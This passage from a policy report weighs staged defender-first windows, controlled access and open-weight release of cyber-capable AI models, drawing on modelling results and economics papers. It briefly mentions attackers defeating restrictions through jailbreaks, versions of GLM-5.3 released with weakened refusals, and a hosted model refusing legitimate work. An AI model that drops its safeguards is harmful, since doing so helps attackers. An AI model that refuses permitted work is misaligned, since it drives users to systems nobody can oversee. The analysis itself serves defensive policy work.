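| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
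| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

The percentages are not probabilities, because Commey spread the combinations evenly across chosen ranges and no evidence shows that each combination is equally likely. Including more cases with severe misuse would make controlled access win more often. When Commey narrowed all the ranges, its share fell to 7.7%, and with wider ranges it rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Some margins are also trivial, at less than 0.01 in 118 of the window's 642 wins.

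The effect of each input on which lever wins is more informative. Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for attackers' substitution. Its share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters for opportunistic misuse, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% across the range for the benefits of release. So in this model, knowing how much unskilled attackers would misuse a public AI model, or how much everyone else would gain from it, matters more than knowing how fast a spy agency can find a substitute.

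The window ranks first in the baseline, but this result needs cautious interpretation. Its best length in the baseline is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so the length is not a recommendation. By the same formula, a half-year window scores −1.105, only slightly better than publishing safeguarded weights immediately.

Controlled access does badly partly because of how Commey defines it. Defenders wait an average of 17 months for substitutes of their own, as if the developer had approved none of them at the start. Anthropic's vetted programme aims to approve defensive users in two days. If fast vetting lets defenders under controlled access deploy at the 2.5 rate used for the window, the score improves from −1.459 to about −1.10, just ahead of immediate safeguarded release. If they also protect as many organisations as the window's selected defenders do, it improves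 to about −0.92, better than any of the four original policies.

Safeguarded open weights may score too well because Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. If they deterred less than about 42%, controlled access would beat immediate safeguarded release in the baseline, even with Commey's slow defenders. Developers published versions of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals within days of its launch, so its safeguards probably deter fewer people than Commey assumes.

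Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well enough to settle a real case. They include how long capable attackers need to find a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without a public release. A developer could collect some of this data during a staged release by recording when each partner gets the model, when the partner's fixes ship and how many people install them.

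### The reversal threshold and releases that cannot be undone

Commey also uses a simpler version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to capability, to derive a threshold above which publishing the weights beats controlled access. Even under restriction, sophisticated attackers have a substitute for part of the future, and a higher substitution rate makes that part larger. At the baseline rate, they have a substitute for 73% of the future, after discounting. Restriction can therefore prevent only the remaining 27% of the harm they would do with permanent access, while defenders and ordinary users still lose the benefits of release.

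Suppose that if attackers could never find a substitute, release would be worse than control by 60% of the harm sophisticated attackers could do with permanent access. Release becomes the better policy when those attackers would have a substitute for more than 60% of the discounted future anyway. With Commey's discount rate, the threshold is a substitution rate of about 0.53 a year, or an average wait of 23 months. The baseline rate of 0.95 is above this threshold, so release is better.

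The threshold does not always exist. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Release is better even if they never find any, provided its ordinary benefits are large enough.

An irreversible loss raises the threshold. In the same example, suppose that permanent access would let sophisticated attackers do one unit of harm a year, and add the one-time cost of 0.38 that Commey assigns to safeguarded open weights. The threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.96. Attackers at 0.95 now fall just below it, so control becomes the better choice even though neither the attackers nor the defenders have changed. The cost arises because a developer can patch or withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded weights, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

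Economists disagree about how much this should slow the adoption of AI in general. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, however many people use it. Gradual adoption then gives society time to learn before it becomes stuck with a harmful use. The paper also finds that faster growth in a technology's capabilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the possible harm grows too. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that some dangers appear only through real use, so adopting sooner can be the quickest way to find them.

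A small example shows why reversibility matters so much to Gans's argument. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does 3 units of harm in both. Adopting it loses 0.2 on average in the first period. If full use reveals the danger and society can then stop, the second period has an expected gain of 0.6, and the trial is worthwhile overall. If society cannot stop, the second period loses another 0.2 on average.

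A developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall published weights. Even after a hosted model is withdrawn, attackers keep the exploits they have already made. The argument for releasing a model to learn from its use is therefore stronger for ordinary errors than for a capability that could do great damage in its first week.

Testing a model before release can reveal some of what a release would, without the exposure to misuse. In a July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic opposed banning them but called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a likely exception. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they are much less useful for predicting how many people would misuse it or how quickly hospitals would adopt it.

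Controlled access can cause lasting losses too, for example if thieves break into the provider or a government uses its control over access for political ends. Commey sets these losses at zero in the baseline. Raising them across the range tested cuts the share of combinations in which controlled access wins from 25.8% to 12.7%.

### How the levers combine

The levers have different costs and fail in different ways:

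| | Staged release | Restricted access | Support for defensive adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | When each group gets the capability | Who may use it and for what | How quickly and widely defenders turn it into protection |
| Whom it delays | Attackers without a substitute, ordinary users and defenders outside the early group | Mainly unskilled attackers, along with defenders who fail vetting or wait for it | Nobody's access, though repairs can slow attackers down |
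| Main cost | Lost use of the model during the delay | Blocked legitimate work, administration and unequal access | Money and skilled labour |
| How it fails | A substitute or leak arrives before defenders finish | Attackers use substitutes, jailbreaks or false identities | Fixes are wrong, late or never installed |
| Reversibility | The developer can extend the wait, but cannot recall weights after publishing them | The developer can tighten or loosen the rules, but cannot recall exploits already written | Funders can stop paying and repairs remain, but nobody can recall a published attack tool |

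Staged release and support for adoption reinforce each other most when time is short. In the five-week example, doubling the window raises P by 0.15 and doubling the defenders' speed raises it by 0.17. Doing both raises it by 0.37, from 0.21 to 0.58, more than the two separate gains combined. With a half-year window, the gain from doing both, from 0.60 to 0.84, is less than the two separate gains combined, because many defenders would have finished in time with either change alone.

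Restriction can undercut this work if it slows defenders as well as attackers. Suppose stricter vetting halves both the attackers' substitution rate and the defenders' deployment speed. With a half-year window, P falls from 0.60 to 0.42, just as it would if the developer halved the window. A measure that slows both sides equally therefore weakens the head start, although it may still keep out unskilled attackers.

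A larger early group can protect more software but is also more likely to leak the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, IAPS proposes a way to avoid this trade-off. A few trusted operators, perhaps in government, would keep sole access to the model and use it to stage realistic attacks on other organisations' systems. A power company, for example, would learn which weaknesses to fix without having access to the model. This moves the risk of leaks to a few operators but leaves the power company to make the repairs, so it works best when the company also gets money or engineers to help.

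For less dangerous capabilities, IAPS suggests widening access as defenders repair existing flaws. Commey similarly recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date alone. Milestones would keep a developer from ending the window before its partners had achieved much. But they could reward delay, since a partner that was slow to patch would keep its exclusive access for longer. The developer could limit that problem by announcing in advance the latest date the window could end.

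Restriction can also make AI use harder to monitor. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that limiting open-weight models without offering well-governed alternatives may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk. Visibility can also fall when a hosted model refuses legitimate work and the user switches, as Hugging Face did, to a model on a private computer, where no provider can see misuse or help with a mistake.

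Developers' incentives can also lead them to overuse one lever and neglect another. Commey notes that a company can profit from restricted access through subscriptions and dependent customers, even when the restriction gives defenders no useful time. Such a company may restrict a model for too long and spend too little on helping others repair their systems. A company that wants to weaken a competitor or set a technical standard may publish weights too soon.

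Governments are similarly tempted to rely on restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it is easier to issue an order to a few AI companies than to set up a programme that needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They accept that tests before release could give defenders useful time. But restriction depends on a single point of control, and a cheaper way to train capable models could suddenly remove that control. Hospitals and utilities would then face new attackers with their old defences if the government had put off helping them because restriction seemed to be working.
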